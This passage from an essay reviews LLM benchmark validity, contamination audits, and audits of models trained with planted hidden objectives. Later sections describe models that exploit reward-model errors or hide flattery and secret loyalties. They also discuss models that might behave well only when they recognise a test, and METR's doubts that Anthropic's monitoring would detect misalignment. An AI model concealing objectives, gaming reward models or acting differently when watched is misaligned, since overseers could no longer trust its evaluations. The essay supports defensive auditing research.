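Larger models do better at most tasks, which could make scores on unrelated benchmarks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each subtask that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains. Differences in training that the parameter count doesn't capture may explain some of the rest.

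Kearns also tried to estimate the capabilities behind the scores. The standard tool from psychology is a factor model,

$$x=Lf+e,$$

where $x$ is a model's list of benchmark scores, $f$ a shorter list of underlying capabilities, $L$ the extent to which each score depends on each capability, and $e$ the error. Fitted to the raw scores, it produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained and tended to rise with size. Kearns took this factor for a stand-in for size. The proposed alternative lets size influence the capabilities and assumes an S-shaped relation between capability and score. It split the dominant factor into two, with shares of 41% and 36%.

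Kearns credits the improvement to separating size from capability, but the thesis's results suggest another cause. A version with the S-shaped relation but no information about size produced almost the same split (41% and 37%), and the new factors still correlated with size. Using the estimated capabilities to predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis gave an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main alternative. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

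### What benchmark designers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how designers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed them to 445.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

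The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a language model calculates with larger numbers.

### Whether correlations are enough

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in scores, so no pattern of correlations can prove validity. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that this causal standard is the wrong one for language models and defends Cronbach and Meehl's older approach.

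A nomological network is a set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable things. On this account, the network gives the construct its meaning. For example, a researcher might state that reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence, then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a series of numbers, and combine them into a reasoning score. If the scores of many models show the expected relations, the benchmark measures reasoning as that network defines it.

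Freiesleben's main objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning. A defender could say that reasoning is the behaviour, but then there is no separate cause, since doing well on one task doesn't make a model do well on another. The defender could also stop talking about models' capabilities, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because such talk helps people predict what models will do.

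Borsboom's objection to any such proposal is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a causal structure should produce correlations, so a benchmark still has to fit the network. Even if there is no causal structure, the fit partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology.

This answer makes correlations a necessary condition, as in the invented table, where they counted against Honesty A but couldn't confirm Honesty B. The condition is easy to meet if the network predicts only positive relations, because capability benchmarks mostly correlate with one another anyway. Predictions that two things are unrelated are riskier and so more informative. Even then, a failed prediction may lead researchers to change the network instead of the benchmark. For example, some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very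 low on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, but accepts that no simple rule settles such conflicts.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, try to avoid choosing between rival accounts of validity. They treat the causal account as a view about what validity is, and a second one, the argument-based account, as a view about how to justify a particular conclusion. If $M$ is the benchmark result, $A$ a set of assumptions and $I$ the conclusion, a valid argument has the form

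$$M\wedge A\rightarrow I.$$

To conclude that an image classifier will do as well on new pictures from the same source as it did on the test pictures, a researcher has to assume, among other things, that the test pictures are a fair sample and weren't in the training data. Concluding that the field has got better at recognising images in general requires further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

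For some targets, however, researchers can test causes directly without locating anything inside the network. For example, they can train a copy of a model on the test questions and see whether the measurement changes, even if they don't know where the model stores memorised questions.

### New wordings for old questions

The partial-input baselines described earlier can't show whether a high score comes from having seen the questions before. For that, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, compare a model's answer to each published question with its answers to two new versions, which change the wording but keep the numbers, facts and answer. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage of the published wording of question $i$ is

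$$D_i=Y_{i,\text{published}}-\tfrac12\big(Y_{i,\text{new 1}}+Y_{i,\text{new 2}}\big).$$

A model that gets the published version and one of the new versions right has an advantage of ½ on that question. The audit averages the advantage over all the questions.

A new version may also be harder simply because someone rewrote it clumsily. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote a negative control, a set of problems that had never been public, and reworded them under the same rules. No model can have memorised these, so any gap between the first version and the others must come from the rewriting or from chance. The observed advantage $\Delta$ is the sum of an effect of exposure $\tau$ and an effect of rewriting $b$:

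$$\Delta=\tau+b.$$

The control gives an estimate of $b$, assuming that rewriting affects both sets of problems about equally. For example, the small model Phi-3-mini solved 82.0% of published questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 80.3% of the new versions. This gap was 1.8 points after rounding, compared with 0.8 points on the control problems. The difference between the two gaps, 1 point, is much smaller than the uncertainty.

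None of the five models in the audit showed a reliable advantage on GSM8K or on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. This is weak evidence that they had none, because when Opoku and Banahene simulated audits with a ten-point advantage built in, their decision rule flagged it in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge.

As a positive control, they then trained four small models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions and left another 100 out. The table shows how many more percentage points the models gained on the leaked questions than on the ones left out, averaged over four training runs.

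| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on new wordings | Difference visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |

Opoku and Banahene estimate that, on average, 76% of what the models gained from the leak carried over to wordings they had never seen, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The audit misses this part because it subtracts scores on the new wordings from scores on the leaked ones. For StableLM, the audit's result would have been in the wrong direction. These were small models that had just trained on a concentrated leak, so the share could be quite different for a large model that trained on the questions once among trillions of words.

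The first attempt at a positive control on ARC failed. The training examples ended with the letter of the right option, such as "Answer: A", but the scoring program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option, not the letter. Training mostly taught the model to favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The training had seemed to go well, and Opoku and Banahene noticed the problem only because they had decided in advance how large an improvement would count as a successful leak.

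In the second attempt, the training examples contained the text of the right option. Compared with the questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 49 points on the published wording and by 51 on the new versions. The audit would therefore have measured an advantage of −2 points for the published wording in a model that had memorised all 100 answers. Its new versions reworded only the question, so the memorised answer still appeared word for word among the options.

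Testing a model on entirely new problems prevents it from relying on memorised answers. On GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems, the accuracy of some model families fell by up to 8%, while others hardly changed. But accuracy can also fall because a model was trained too heavily on one style of problem, or because the new problems are slightly harder.

### Models with planted objectives

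A safety audit that finds nothing wrong needs a positive control too. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described the supposed errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits, so there was probably a hidden objective for an audit to find.

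Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to elicit the objective. The fourth team, which could chat with the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not find it.

The exercise shows that an audit can succeed, but three out of four is a poor estimate of how often audits do, because the teams had different access and all audited the same model. The exercise also had no normal model as a negative control, so it doesn't show how often a team would report a hidden objective that wasn't there.

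Automated auditors allow many more attempts. Anthropic researchers later gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the objective in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In 2026, *AuditBench* extended this kind of test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. Behaviours that a model had learned from documents were easier to find than those it had learned from demonstrations, so an auditor's success rate depends partly on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Nobody knows which kind of training a naturally occurring objective would resemble. Karvonen and colleagues found that verbalisers did well on planted secrets but added nothing on ordinary behaviour, which is a reason to expect real cases to be harder.

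### Outside review of a company's risk report

AI companies combine such tests into an overall judgement of whether their models are safe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models and rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous report rated it "very low", and Anthropic thinks the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

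Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that their known misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies their developers didn't intend, should do little harm. It thinks it very unlikely that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed. Its evidence comes partly from its own assessment of the models and partly from experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm.

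Several of these steps rely on tests that found little, so their strength depends on whether the tests would have found more had it been there. Anthropic says the tests might have missed something because models may hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same result as one that always behaves well.

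METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

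Anthropic and METR therefore agree that the risk is low, but METR doubts that the tests would detect a higher risk if there were one. If limited capabilities are the main reason for the low rating, that reason gets weaker with each more capable model, whatever the tests show.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its tests without repeating them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

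METR had much more access for a second review in November, including extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.
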